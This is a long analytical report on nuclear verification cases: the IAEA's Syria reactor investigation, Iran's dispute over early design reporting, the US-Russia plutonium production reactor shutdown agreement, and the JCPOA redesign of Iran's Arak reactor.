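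In May 2011, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It explained that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It did not assess the purpose of three other places that governments had linked to the reactor, which inspectors had not seen.

A smaller Syrian case ended differently because Syria eventually let inspectors check its story. In 2008 and 2009, inspectors found unexpected uranium particles at a small research reactor near Damascus. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples did not support either explanation. It then admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake (uranium concentrate) produced at a plant in Homs. Inspectors sampled that plant in April 2011, found nothing that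 contradicted the new account, and returned the matter to routine safeguards.

### The breach found in 2011

On 9 June 2011, the IAEA's board found that Syria had breached its safeguards agreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Syria breached it by not declaring the reactor's construction and not providing design information. Nobody had found any fuel for the reactor, and the board did not have to show that Syria had diverted nuclear material or planned to build a weapon.

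The finding depended on the deadline in Code 3.1. Under the original rule, Syria could have argued that the reactor was still more than 180 days from receiving fuel. The IAEA had neither the fuel nor a construction schedule, so it would have struggled to prove otherwise. Under the modified rule, Syria's report must already have been years overdue when Israel bombed the building.

The director general's report and the board's resolution both cite Code 3.1 and concern the same obligation, but they cite slightly different articles of the agreement. The report cites Articles 42 and 43, while the resolution, which the IAEA (2011) made public the same day, cites Articles 41 and 42.

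The board also reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. For the next thirteen years, the agency kept asking for access and information and got very little of either.

### What inspectors found after the change of government

Inspectors first reached the three related sites in 2024 and took samples there before President Bashar al-Assad fell from power that December. In June 2025 his successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). That September the agency reported that the 2024 samples contained chemically processed natural uranium. The new authorities told inspectors they could not explain it, according to The New Arab.

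On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the agency about another site that it had never declared, and invited inspectors to examine it. In August they verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Murphy (2026) writes in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that 55 tonnes of it were fuel rods, which Syria had made at its own plant. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria seems to have had roughly enough fuel for a first core.

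Syrian crews were meanwhile excavating the reactor site. Inspectors visited on 29 August and saw that the uncovered cooling infrastructure was consistent with that of a reactor, according to AP's *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*. The IAEA could now also say that, of the three related sites, one was for converting uranium or making fuel, another was for storing construction materials, and the third had also stored materials and was meant for reprocessing. Together with the reactor and its fuel, these sites would have given Syria most of what it needed to produce separated plutonium. Grossi, the director general, told reporters on 7 September that the reactor was nearly complete when Israel bombed it and was of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons (Murphy, 2026).

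These discoveries support the inference the agency drew in 2011 from much thinner evidence. They also add legal grounds for finding a breach, because Syria had to report the 73 tonnes of uranium metal whichever version of Code 3.1 applied, and it should have declared the fuel plant and the fuel store as well as the reactor. The new government has since given the IAEA accounting reports and design information for all three facilities, about 19 years after Israel destroyed the reactor.

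On 9 September 2026 the board unanimously ended its finding of non-compliance, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog’s board ends probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear program*. The uranium will stay in Syria under seals and surveillance, and the excavation continues.

### Iran and the modified rule

Unlike Syria, Iran has announced its planned reactors publicly, but it disputes that the modified rule binds it. It accepted the rule in 2003 but stopped applying it on 23 February 2021, after the United States had left the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

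In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's mission to the IAEA argues that reporting new facilities early is not a safeguards obligation. It says that early reporting was one of several voluntary measures Iran took on as part of the JCPOA, and that the JCPOA allowed Iran to stop once the other parties broke their commitments. The United States had withdrawn, and Britain, France and Germany had, according to Iran, broken their promises. Iran's parliament then passed a law to end the voluntary measures. Iran accepts that the original 180-day rule still applies and says it will provide information on new facilities "in due time".

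In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA replied that Iran cannot suspend part of the technical annex alone, because Article 39 of its safeguards agreement allows changes to the annex only if Iran and the agency both agree. The agency added that the JCPOA has no legal effect on Iran's obligations under the safeguards agreement.

The IAEA has the better legal argument. Iran is right that the JCPOA also covered the modified rule, but repeating an existing obligation in a second agreement does not make that obligation depend on the second agreement. Iran's position has also shifted. In February 2024 it told the agency that the rule was "suspended", which implies that an obligation existed, but in 2025 it denied that there was one. The board called the rule "a legal obligation for Iran" in June 2024, but neither this nor the agency's repeated letters changed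 Iran's behaviour. The IAEA says Iran is the only country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified rule.

As a result, Iran has given inspectors no early design information on any of the new reactors it has announced, although the agency asked for it. In June 2023 the website of Iran's atomic energy organisation indicated that Iran had chosen locations for several power reactors and a research reactor. That November the organisation's head, Mohammad Eslami, spoke of excavation "in the coming days" for the main building of a planned reactor called IR-360. The website also announced that construction had started on the Hormoz nuclear power plants.

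Inspectors can learn from an announcement on a website that a reactor is coming, but the announcement does not include drawings to compare with the building or a date for their first visit. If Iran keeps to the original rule, inspectors may first see these plants when the walls are up and the pipes are in place. For a large power reactor of an established type, this mostly makes inspection more expensive and less thorough. The delay could be more serious for the research reactor, because its fuel, power and room for targets would largely determine how useful it could be for making plutonium, and inspectors would learn these from early design information before construction was far advanced.

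Iran has also declared an enrichment plant whose exact location the IAEA still did not know as of June 2026. The agency had planned to examine the plant's design and verify it on site in June 2025, but cancelled when Israel attacked. Iran later said that the plant had also been attacked. In February 2026 the agency offered to go through the design information in Tehran instead.

### Finding a reactor that nobody has declared

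Inspectors verify a reactor's design by comparing the building with the description that the state has declared. Syria gave them no description of the building at Dair Alzour, and they didn't know it existed, so they couldn't use seals or cameras there either. Proposals to check declared data centres have the same weakness, because a government could leave one off its list.

Other methods might have found the Syrian reactor before 2007, but each had drawbacks. Commercial satellites had photographed the building for years, but its added walls and roof helped hide what it was. The reactor had never run, so it gave off none of the heat that analysts now look for at Yongbyon. Graphite, barite and pumps have ordinary industrial uses, so a single order for any of them would have proved little. An Additional Protocol would have given inspectors more information and wider access, but Syria did not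 have one.

That left intelligence from other governments, which decide for themselves what to share and when. Israel bombed the reactor without first telling the IAEA. Governments may also have known about Syria's uranium before the agency did. Israel had been closely watching a place called "Site 99" for two years, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and two Israeli officials said that Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the reactor project there. This is probably the store that Syria declared in July 2026. If so, Israel was watching it well before inspectors could seal anything inside.

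## Russia's last plutonium production reactors: conversion planned, shutdown chosen

Unlike Syria and Iraq, Russia was a recognised nuclear-weapon state and had not promised to forgo nuclear weapons, so its plutonium production broke no treaty. Even so, by 1992 it had shut down 10 of the 13 reactors that the Soviet Union had built to produce plutonium for weapons. The last three, two at Seversk (formerly Tomsk-7) and one at Zheleznogorsk (formerly Krasnoyarsk-26), kept running because they also supplied heat and electricity to the Siberian cities around them.

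GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, shows how heavily the cities depended on the reactors for heat and electricity. Nearly 300,000 people lived there, and winter temperatures could fall to −40°C. The Seversk reactors supplied about 70 percent of that city's heat and electricity, and the plant had sold its surplus to nearby Tomsk since 1973. The Zheleznogorsk reactor supplied 60 percent of its city's heat and 98 percent of its electricity.

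In principle, Russia could have kept running the reactors for heat and left the plutonium in the spent fuel. But the fuel was uranium metal in aluminium casings, which corrode in water, as the magnesium alloy casings at Yongbyon do. Perry (1997), in *Stemming Russia's Plutonium Tide*, explains that Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, had too little storage space and poor control over the chemistry of its pools. It therefore usually reprocessed the fuel within a year of unloading it. This continued even after October 1994, when Russia said it would no longer turn the separated plutonium into metal for weapons and its defence ministry stopped paying for it.

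Estimates of the reactors' output vary. White House fact sheets in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) put it at 1.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year, while GAO later gave a figure of up to 1.2 tonnes. A White House assessment of the US programme also gave about 1.2 tonnes, but noted that actual production figures were classified. GAO equated 1.2 tonnes with about 300 weapons a year. By the IAEA's more cautious measure, it is 150 significant quantities.

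To make 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, the three reactors together need an average heat output of about 3,300 MW, by the rule of thumb of 1 gram per megawatt-day. That is only slightly more than the output of the single reactor at Bushehr, but a power reactor of that size makes roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year. Most of the difference comes from the fuel and how long it stays in the core, which is why engineers thought they could eliminate most of the plutonium production while maintaining the heat output.

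### From a shutdown deal to a conversion deal

In June 1994, US Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an agreement to shut the reactors by 2000. It never entered into force. The United States wanted a firm date and had promised only to help find money for replacement power plants, while Russia wanted the money assured first.

Staff of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute first raised the idea of conversion in late 1992 with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose engineers had helped convert the fuel of an American production reactor. US officials resisted for several years. They worried about their liability if they upgraded reactors that could never meet Western safety standards, and feared that conversion would remove the urgency of replacing the reactors. Russia's nuclear safety regulator had urged US officials to support permanent shutdown.

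They eventually changed their minds because of cost. Joint studies in 1995 estimated that conversion would cost about $160 million, which the two countries could share. Perry gives $700 million to $1 billion for replacement coal or gas plants, and $1 billion to $3 billion for nuclear ones.

On 23 September 1997, Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement, which took effect immediately. Russia agreed to convert its three working reactors by the end of 2000 and to keep their new plutonium out of weapons. Both countries promised never to restart the production reactors they had already shut, including all 14 in the United States. The agreement lies outside IAEA safeguards, so each country's monitors check the other's compliance.

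### What conversion would have changed

The existing cores ran mainly on natural uranium, which the operators removed at low burn-up. The new fuel would have contained enriched uranium from dismantled warheads. Enrichment would have reduced the amount of plutonium produced, and longer irradiation would have raised the share of plutonium-240 in it.

Perry reports that the new fuel would have produced at least 10 to 100 times less plutonium, depending on its uranium content and on how long and how intensely the operators irradiated it. Cutting 1.5 tonnes a year by those factors leaves 15 to 150 kg a year, and even 15 kg is nearly two significant quantities. But this plutonium would have been poorly suited to weapons, and it could have stayed in the spent fuel because the new fuel would not have needed reprocessing.

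A companion agreement, the U.S. Department of Defense and Minatom's *Agreement Between DOD and Minatom* (1997), covered the engineering and funding. The work could include new fuel channels and graphite sleeves, better safety systems, production lines for the new fuel, and repairs to the spent-fuel pools. The Pentagon initially offered up to $10 million and tied its help to agreed milestones. It could audit the use of its assistance up to three times a year, with 30 days' notice. These audits would have shown whether Minatom had spent the money properly, but verifying the plutonium limits required separate checks.

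### Why the governments dropped it

The United States spent about $42.5 million between 1994 and 2001 exploring conversion. GAO attributes the failure to "numerous technical and political obstacles" without listing them. Perry's account, written before the project collapsed, suggests several of them.

One problem was the fuel, because Russia proposed using highly enriched uranium from warheads. Minatom and the Russian regulator expected this to speed up certification of the converted reactors, and some US officials agreed because low-enriched fuel would have required a new plant to dilute the uranium. Other US officials objected that the United States was trying to persuade other countries to stop using highly enriched uranium in civilian reactors. The spent fuel would also have contained a lot of unused highly enriched uranium, giving Russia a new reason to reprocess it. Conversion with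 this fuel would have cut plutonium production, but it would also have meant regularly moving another weapons-usable material through two civilian heating plants.

Safety was another problem. The reactors had started up between 1964 and 1968 with a design life of 20 years, and they had no containment structure. Russian regulators told GAO that one of the Seversk reactors had suffered a ruptured coolant pipe and a partial meltdown, and that in 1999 it had ejected spent fuel onto its top. Conversion would have let the operators run the reactors at lower power and made a fire less likely if a reactor lost its coolant, but the reactors would still have been very old.

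Delay made conversion less worthwhile. The US defence and energy departments spent much of 1996 arguing over who should manage and pay for the project. Perry expected the reactors to reach the end of their scheduled lives in about 2010, and the 1997 agreement required Russia to close them at the end of their normal lifetimes. Converting them in 2000 would therefore have reduced plutonium output for about ten years, but converting them in 2005 would have done so for only about five, at much the same cost. A replacement plant would not have lost value through delay, because the cities would need it whenever the reactors closed.

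### Coal plants and permanent shutdown

In 2001 the two countries agreed to pursue fossil-fuelled plants instead, and in March 2003 they amended the 1997 agreement accordingly. The United States would pay to refurbish a 1953 coal-fired plant at Seversk and build a new one at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would permanently shut down the reactors once the plants could supply enough heat and electricity.

The US Department of Energy first estimated the cost at $466 million, but its officials told GAO it might reach $1 billion. That was about the price that had made conversion look attractive in 1995. The United States decided to pay for the construction because it feared that Russian budget problems would prolong plutonium production. GAO pointed out that this gave Russia little reason to keep costs down.

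Russia also turned down a chance to make less plutonium in the meantime. In 2003, officials from both countries identified three interim measures, the simplest of which was to shut the reactors down for longer in summer, when the cities needed less heat. Together, the measures could have cut output by up to a quarter, or about a third of a tonne a year. Minatom replied that it would rather concentrate on closing the reactors quickly. A US State Department official thought Russia more likely refused because it did not want Americans inside the reactors to verify the reduction.

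Closing the reactors also threatened jobs. A Russian deputy minister predicted in 2002 that 10,000 to 13,000 people in the two cities would lose their jobs. Some of these workers knew how to process weapons material. GAO warned that Russia might protect the jobs by keeping the reactors running longer than necessary, and criticised the Department of Energy for having no plan to deal with the problem.

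The 2003 agreement set deadlines of the end of 2005 for Seversk and the end of 2006 for Zheleznogorsk, but the Department of Energy did not expect to finish the plants until 2008 and 2011. Russia shut the Seversk reactors in April and June 2008 and the Zheleznogorsk reactor in April 2010. At GAO's maximum rate, the three reactors could have made more than 8 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium from 2001 to 2007, after conversion should have stopped its production.

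### What the monitors could check

The White House fact sheets of 1997 describe different checks for three parts of the agreement:

| Subject | Commitment | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors already shut, in both countries | Never restart them | Seals or other monitoring equipment, with periodic visits |
| Converted reactors in Russia | Make no more weapon-grade plutonium | Measurements of random samples of fresh fuel, and monitoring devices where fuel leaves the reactor |
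| Newly produced Russian plutonium in storage | Keep it out of weapons | Tags and seals on containers, and measurements of randomly selected containers |

Russia never converted the reactors, so the second set of checks was never used. By 2004, according to GAO, monitors were regularly inspecting the shut-down reactors, and US representatives were verifying how much plutonium the operating ones had produced.

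Checking a shut reactor is simple, as it was during the freeze at Yongbyon. Monitors can seal a few essential items and return occasionally to see whether the seals are intact.

The two countries argued more over stored plutonium. The United States wanted to monitor all the plutonium Russia had produced since its announcement in October 1994, while Russia wanted to start from the signing of the new agreements. They settled on all material that Russia reprocessed in 1997 or later, which included plutonium produced since the beginning of 1995. The negotiators expected this to amount to between 4.5 and 9 tonnes. The upper figure matches six years of production at 1.5 tonnes a year.

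The monitors measured some containers to confirm that the plutonium was weapon-grade and newly produced. If they had only counted containers, Russia could have filled them with plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel and used the new material in warheads. In principle, the monitors could test the grade by measuring the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The U.S. Department of State's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement 2010 Amendment* (2010), a related treaty on disposing of surplus plutonium, sets the limit for weapon-grade material at a ratio of 0.10. That is about 9 percent plutonium-240, slightly looser than the usual 7 percent. The build-up of americium, which exposed North Korea's false declaration, can indicate the material's age.

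A radiation detector good enough to make these measurements also records the exact mix of isotopes, which a weapon state may regard as secret. In the late 1990s, American and Russian laboratories were developing a solution called an information barrier. A computer analyses the detector's data inside a closed system and shows the monitors only whether the material passes the test. The owner has to trust that the equipment does not leak the data, and the monitors have to trust that the owner has not rigged it to show a pass. The fact sheets do not specify what equipment the monitors used at the Russian stores.

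Secrecy had already delayed the agreement. In December 1994, Russia halted talks on monitoring until the two governments had a separate agreement on exchanging classified data. In August 1995, the laboratories partly avoided the problem by agreeing to exchange proprietary but unclassified information and to show it only to people working on the project.

Minatom officials doubted that this was worth the trouble. Russia already had the world's largest stocks of weapons-usable material, so setting aside 9 tonnes would hardly restrict its arsenal. They had a point about the arsenal, but ending production still limited how much material Russia would have to guard. The agreement was also the first in which the two countries restricted the material for warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them.

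### Verifying a running reactor and a cold one

Monitors at a converted reactor would have had to confirm that every fuel load was of the agreed type and was unloaded on schedule. A reactor making weapon-grade plutonium would have looked much the same from outside as a compliant one, because both would have been heating the city. An enriched core might also have had enough spare neutrons to irradiate natural uranium in some of its channels. Sampling the declared fresh fuel would not have revealed this, so the devices monitoring the discharge area would have had to detect it.

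At a shut reactor, any sustained heat from a chain reaction is a violation, and the owner has less to hide than at an operating one. Russia's behaviour reflected this difference. When the United States proposed reciprocal visits in November 1994, Russia refused access to the three operating reactors but offered to show American officials similar ones it had already closed. It agreed to visits to the operating reactors only the following year.

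Shutdown is also harder to reverse than conversion. A converted reactor still has trained staff, working pumps and a supply of fuel, and its operator might resume plutonium production by refitting the core and loading the old type of fuel. Restarting a reactor that has been cold for years requires replacing aged equipment and finding staff. Proposals to power down AI chips as a fallback rely on another advantage of shutdown, which is that an idle machine is easier to check than one doing permitted work.

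But shutting down the reactors meant replacing their heat and electricity. The shutdown took until 2010 and may have cost several times the estimate for conversion. It was possible because coal could supply the heat and electricity instead and the United States was willing to pay. Iran insisted on keeping a reactor at Arak, so negotiators had to settle for a redesign.

It is unclear whether any monitoring under the 1997 agreement continues in 2026. *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*, a US National Nuclear Security Administration page still online in May 2009, described monitoring of shut reactors in both countries and of at least 9 tonnes of Russian plutonium, once Russia had reprocessed all of it. Relations have since deteriorated badly, and Russia suspended the separate plutonium disposition agreement in 2016 and withdrew from it in 2025. Neither step automatically ended the agreement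 on production reactors.

If the visits have stopped, the stored plutonium is a greater worry than the reactors. A restarted reactor would release at least hundreds of megawatts of heat, which satellites could probably detect. Russia could empty a container inside a guarded store without producing any such sign, and monitors who returned years later might find the right amount of plutonium but be unable to tell whether it was the same material.

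## The agreed redesign of Iran's Arak reactor

Iran's heavy-water reactor near the city of Arak was still under construction when governments began negotiating over it, so engineers could change its design before anything inside became radioactive. Russia's Siberian reactors, by contrast, had run for decades before engineers proposed converting them.

Iran tried to buy a heavy-water reactor in the 1990s, according to *Arak Nuclear Complex*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. Iran secretly approached at least four suppliers without success, then began building a reactor itself with help from unidentified foreign experts. It said it would use the reactor to make medical isotopes and to test nuclear fuel and materials.

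Inspectors struggled to follow the work. Iran kept them out between August 2008 and August 2009, and once builders finished the reactor's dome, the IAEA could no longer monitor progress from a distance. When inspectors returned, they found that the plant matched the design information they had. But in May 2013 the IAEA reported that Iran had not updated its Design Information Questionnaire since 2006.

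### Plutonium from the original design

The original design, which the IAEA calls IR-40, had a heat output of 40 MW and used heavy water as both moderator and coolant. Iran never published all the details, so outside analysts have relied on a model that Willig, Futsaether and Kippe built from Iranian publications in *Converting the Iranian Heavy Water Reactor IR-40 to a More Proliferation-Resistant Reactor* (2012). In this model, the core holds 10 tonnes of uranium dioxide, containing about 8.7 tonnes of natural uranium, in 150 tubes with 18 fuel rods each.

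At 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, such a reactor would make 12 kg a year if it ran at full power for 300 days. Published estimates are lower. *Plutonium*, a chapter of a guide to the 2015 nuclear deal, gives 6 to 8 kg a year, and Hickey (2021), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives 11 kg. The estimates probably differ because they assume different operating schedules. By any of these figures, the reactor could have made roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, as India's 40 MW CIRUS reactor did on average between 1963 and 2010.

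The plutonium would also have built up on the site. *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, an April 2014 article by Ahmad, von Hippel and two other Princeton University researchers, assumed that fuel would stay in the core for about 3.5 years and that the operator would replace a third of it at a time. After the third refuelling, the cooling pool would hold 27 kg of plutonium and the core could hold up to 20 kg more, for a total of close to 50 kg, enough for about six weapons. Plutonium from fuel that had spent 3.5 years in the reactor would be 21 percent plutonium-240, well outside the weapon-grade range but still usable in a weapon.

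Iran could have obtained purer plutonium by unloading the fuel sooner. In *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor*, Christensen, Huber and colleagues (2014) calculate that after 270 days at full power the core would contain 8 kg of plutonium, about 93 percent of it plutonium-239. A single core load could have supplied a full significant quantity at the threshold of weapon grade. Iran would still have had to reprocess the fuel, and Ahmad and colleagues knew of no evidence that it was building a plant to do so.

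### The precedent of Es-Salam

The Princeton researchers based their proposal partly on a dispute over Es-Salam, a heavy-water reactor that China built in Algeria. In early 1991, American satellites photographed the construction site in an isolated part of the country. That April, the Washington Times reported that the reactor was for weapons. *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance* (Burr, 2007) published declassified American documents on the case. Military analysts were suspicious because an anti-aircraft missile battery stood nearby and the site had no visible power lines. The cooling towers also looked large enough for a reactor of up to 50 MW. State Department analysts were concerned but not convinced that the project was military.

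The United States estimated that the reactor could make 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year if it had a power of 50 MW and ran on natural uranium. China then told the United States that the design power was 15 MW and that the fuel would contain 3 percent uranium-235, which reduced the American estimate to slightly less than 1 kg a year. The lower power alone would have reduced it to between 3 and 4 kg, and the enriched fuel accounts for the rest of the drop.

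The estimate fell because China had supplied new information, not because anyone had changed the reactor. That information depended on China's honesty until inspectors could check it. China had publicly stated in April that the power was 10 MW, and in late June American analysts still could not explain the size of the cooling towers. The crisis eased because Algeria and China also agreed to IAEA inspections, which began in 1992.

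When Algeria inaugurated the Es-Salam reactor on 21 December 1993, it announced that it would join the NPT (IAEA's *Address by the Minister for Foreign Affairs of Algeria* (1994)), and it joined in 1995. Nuclear Engineering International still gave the reactor's power as 15 MW when the reactor restarted after a later Chinese upgrade. Burr did not know in 2007 whether American intelligence had ever solved the puzzle of the cooling towers. Es-Salam is a good precedent for the technical solution at Arak because it combined low power with slightly enriched fuel, but it offers little guidance on verifying that a state has changed a design.

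### The options in 2014

In November 2013, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to halt construction at Arak for six months while they negotiated. The six powers wanted Iran to replace the reactor with a light-water one. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had first offered in 2005 to help Iran obtain such a reactor. Other proposals kept the heavy-water reactor but changed its fuel, its power or both.

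Each of these options reduces the number of neutrons that uranium-238 captures. Lower power does so by reducing the number of fissions. With enriched fuel, less plutonium forms per fission, because the amount depends roughly on how many uranium-238 nuclei there are for each nucleus of uranium-235:

| Share of uranium-235 in the fuel | Uranium-238 nuclei per uranium-235 nucleus |
|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 140 |
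| 3 percent | 32 |
| 3.67 percent | 26 |
| 5 percent | 19 |
| 19.75 percent | 4 |

Plutonium production falls by less than these ratios suggest, because the uranium-238 nuclei in dense natural uranium partly shield one another from neutrons, and this shielding weakens as their number falls. Christensen and colleagues report that, in the Norwegian model, switching the 40 MW reactor to 3 percent fuel would cut its plutonium output from 10 kg to 3.9 kg a year. Output would fall by a factor of 2.6, while the ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235 nuclei would fall more than fourfold.

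Enriched fuel does not harm isotope production, because making isotopes and making plutonium use the same spare neutrons. In a natural-uranium core, uranium-238 absorbs nearly all of these neutrons, so the core must be large and run at high power to leave some for isotope targets. A much smaller core with enriched fuel can supply as many to the targets. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that a core with 5 percent enriched fuel running at 10 MW would provide as many neutrons for isotope production and research as the original core at 40 MW.

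Lowering the power reduces plutonium production proportionally and solves a cooling problem. Willig and colleagues had proposed keeping the power at 40 MW while using enriched fuel in only 60 of the 150 tubes. Kemp (2015) pointed out in *Two Methods for Converting a Heavy-Water Research Reactor to Use Low-Enriched-Uranium Fuel* that each tube would then give off 2.5 times as much heat. The water would have to flow 2.5 times as fast, and because resistance in the pipes rises with the square of the speed, the pumps would have to overcome about six times the pressure. At 16 MW, the existing cooling would be enough.

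The type of light-water reactor the six powers preferred has a small core at the bottom of a pool and typically uses fuel with just under 20 percent uranium-235. At 20 MW, it would make only about 0.7 kg of plutonium a year. These reactors are also good at making isotopes. Ahmad and colleagues counted nine isotope-producing reactors of 10 to 30 MW that countries had started building since 1980. Eight were light-water pool reactors, and the ninth was Es-Salam.

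Fuel for the light-water reactor would have given Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium to almost 20 percent, from which reaching weapon grade takes much less work. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that fuelling a light-water reactor would take twice as much enrichment capacity as fuelling the Arak reactor at the same power with uranium enriched to 5 percent. Their own design would make less than 1 kg of plutonium a year, about the same as the light-water reactor.

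Iran refused to scrap the reactor. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, called it a scientific and technological achievement, though he was willing to change the design so that it made less plutonium. Iran also argued at first that it was too late to convert the reactor. Kemp wrote his study to show otherwise. He found that Iran could use enriched fuel without altering the hardware, either by dispersing the uranium in aluminium or by adding some ordinary water to the heavy water to absorb surplus neutrons. Iran later agreed to a conversion and produced its own design, with a smaller core, enriched fuel and half the original power.

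### What Annex I specified

The parties adopted this design in July 2015 as part of the JCPOA. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the nuclear commitments, and an attachment gives preliminary figures for the reactor. The table compares these figures with those of the original design.

| | Original design | Agreed design |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output | 40 MW | No more than 20 MW |
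| Coolant and moderator | Heavy water | Heavy water |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 0.7 percent | Up to 3.67 percent |
| Uranium dioxide in the core | About 10 tonnes | About 350 kg |
| Total uranium-235 in a fresh core | About 62 kg | About 11 kg |
| Height of the fuel | 3.4 m | 1.1 m |

The redesign halved the reactor's power but cut the amount of uranium-235 by more than 80 percent, so each kilogram of uranium-235 has to produce nearly three times as much heat. This requires nearly three times as many neutrons to pass through the fuel, which makes the agreed design the better research reactor despite its lower power. It has 25 irradiation channels in and around the core, compared with a reported eight in the original.

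The attachment also estimates that at the end of a cycle of about 250 days the core would contain about 850 grams of plutonium-239, making up about 78 percent of all its plutonium. The total and the number of cycles needed for a significant quantity follow from this:

total plutonium per cycle = 850 g ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1,090 g, or about 1.1 kg

cycles needed for 8 kg = 8,000 g ÷ 1,090 g ≈ 7.3

Seven cycles would yield slightly less than 8 kg, and Iran would pass 8 kg during the eighth. This would take about five years if the reactor never stopped, and longer in practice. At Hickey's estimate of about 1.2 kg a year, it would take almost seven years.

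The figures are consistent with one another. Running at 20 MW for 250 days releases 5,000 megawatt-days of heat, which requires fissioning about 5 kg of material. Some uranium-235 also absorbs neutrons without splitting, so the core should use up around 6 kg of its 11 kg. In the attachment, the share is about 60 percent, or nearly 7 kg. With natural uranium, the same heat would have produced up to 5 kg of plutonium, so the change of fuel cuts plutonium production by roughly four-fifths, and the lower power halves what is left.

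### Closing the other routes

The new design would still have made some plutonium. By itself, it would not have stopped Iran from saving up spent fuel, refitting the reactor with its old core or learning to reprocess. Annex I therefore added other commitments:

| What Iran could otherwise have done | What it agreed to | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactor to the original design | Remove the core vessel and fill its openings with concrete | Permanently |
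| Make fuel for the original design | Stop producing and testing that fuel | No end date |
| Save up spent fuel | Send all of it abroad | The reactor's lifetime |
| Separate the plutonium | Do no reprocessing or research on it | 15 years |
| Practise separation in hot cells | Keep the cells under 6 cubic metres unless the other parties approve | 15 years |
| Alter the design while working out its details | Submit the final design for joint approval | Before approval |
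| Build something different | Let the IAEA monitor construction | During construction |

The core vessel, or calandria, is the tank that holds the heavy water and the fuel tubes. Iran kept it but had to make it unusable in a way that inspectors could verify, and did so with concrete by January 2016. This was one of the simplest checks in the deal, because inspectors could see the concrete and did not have to monitor how Iran used a working machine.

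The fuel mattered because Iran had made considerable progress in making it. In May 2013, Iran told the IAEA that it planned to finish 55 fuel assemblies by August, more than a third of the 150 it needed. Under Annex I, the existing fuel would stay under continuous monitoring until the new reactor was running. Iran would then convert the fuel to another chemical form or exchange it for natural uranium. An international partnership would make the first core load of new fuel outside Iran and later help Iran make its own.

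Hickey regards the removal of spent fuel as the critical provision, since any research reactor will eventually accumulate enough plutonium for a weapon. Iran had to send the fuel abroad within a year of unloading it, or whenever the receiving country considered it safe to move. If it left within a year, the core and pool together would rarely contain more than about 3 kg of plutonium. The second condition could allow a longer delay, since spent fuel from power reactors usually cools for five years before transport. If the receiving country insisted on five years for Arak's fuel, about 6 kg could build up in the pool, with up to another 1.1 kg in the core. The total would be close to a significant quantity, so the timing of shipments was nearly as important as the promise to make them. Operators can ship fuel sooner if they put less in each cask.

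Iran was also barred from separating plutonium from whatever remained. The ban on reprocessing had an exception for extracting medical isotopes from irradiated uranium targets, which requires hot cells. Staff in Iraq and Libya had practised separating plutonium in such facilities. Annex I limited the cells' size and location, and required the cells used to examine fuel to be physically separate from those used for isotopes. Iranian specialists could examine irradiated fuel at Arak only by methods that left it intact, and any test that required cutting or dissolving it had to take place abroad.

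The two remaining commitments went beyond ordinary safeguards. Under a safeguards agreement, a state chooses its own design, and inspectors check only that the building matches it. At Arak, Iran had to submit the final design to the Joint Commission, which was made up of the deal's parties and aimed to finish its review within three months. The review mattered because the figures in the attachment were preliminary and the parties could adjust them. The IAEA would then monitor construction and report to a working group of the other parties, which would confirm that the building followed the approved design. Iran also had to give the agency a new Design Information Questionnaire that included the planned isotope production and operating programme.

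### Weapon-grade plutonium and "normal operation"

Annex I requires the redesigned reactor to minimise plutonium production and not to produce weapon-grade plutonium "in normal operation". This commitment is narrower than the claim, often made, that the reactor would be unable to make weapon-grade plutonium. Reuters' *World powers to help Iran redesign reactor as part of nuclear deal* (2015), for example, reported that the six powers would help redesign it "so that it cannot produce weapons-grade plutonium".

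The estimate that 78 percent of the plutonium would be plutonium-239 applies only at the end of a full cycle, when the fuel has released about 16,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne of uranium. Earlier in the cycle, a higher share would be plutonium-239.

Enriched fuel makes it easier to keep plutonium pure. Fuel with more uranium-235 needs fewer neutrons passing through it to release the same heat, so less of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Kemp calculated that plutonium in the original Arak core would pass the 7 percent limit for plutonium-240 at a burn-up of about 1,550 megawatt-days per tonne. In his best design with fuel enriched to 5 percent, it would pass that limit at about 9,860.

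Kemp's core could therefore make weapon-grade plutonium in fairly normal operation, but at only 19 percent of the original reactor's rate, or about 5 grams a day instead of 27, with both running at 40 MW. He concluded that the smaller quantity easily outweighed the higher grade. The negotiators went further by choosing a small core that uses up most of its uranium-235 in each cycle, which makes plutonium poorly suited to weapons as long as the operator completes the cycle.

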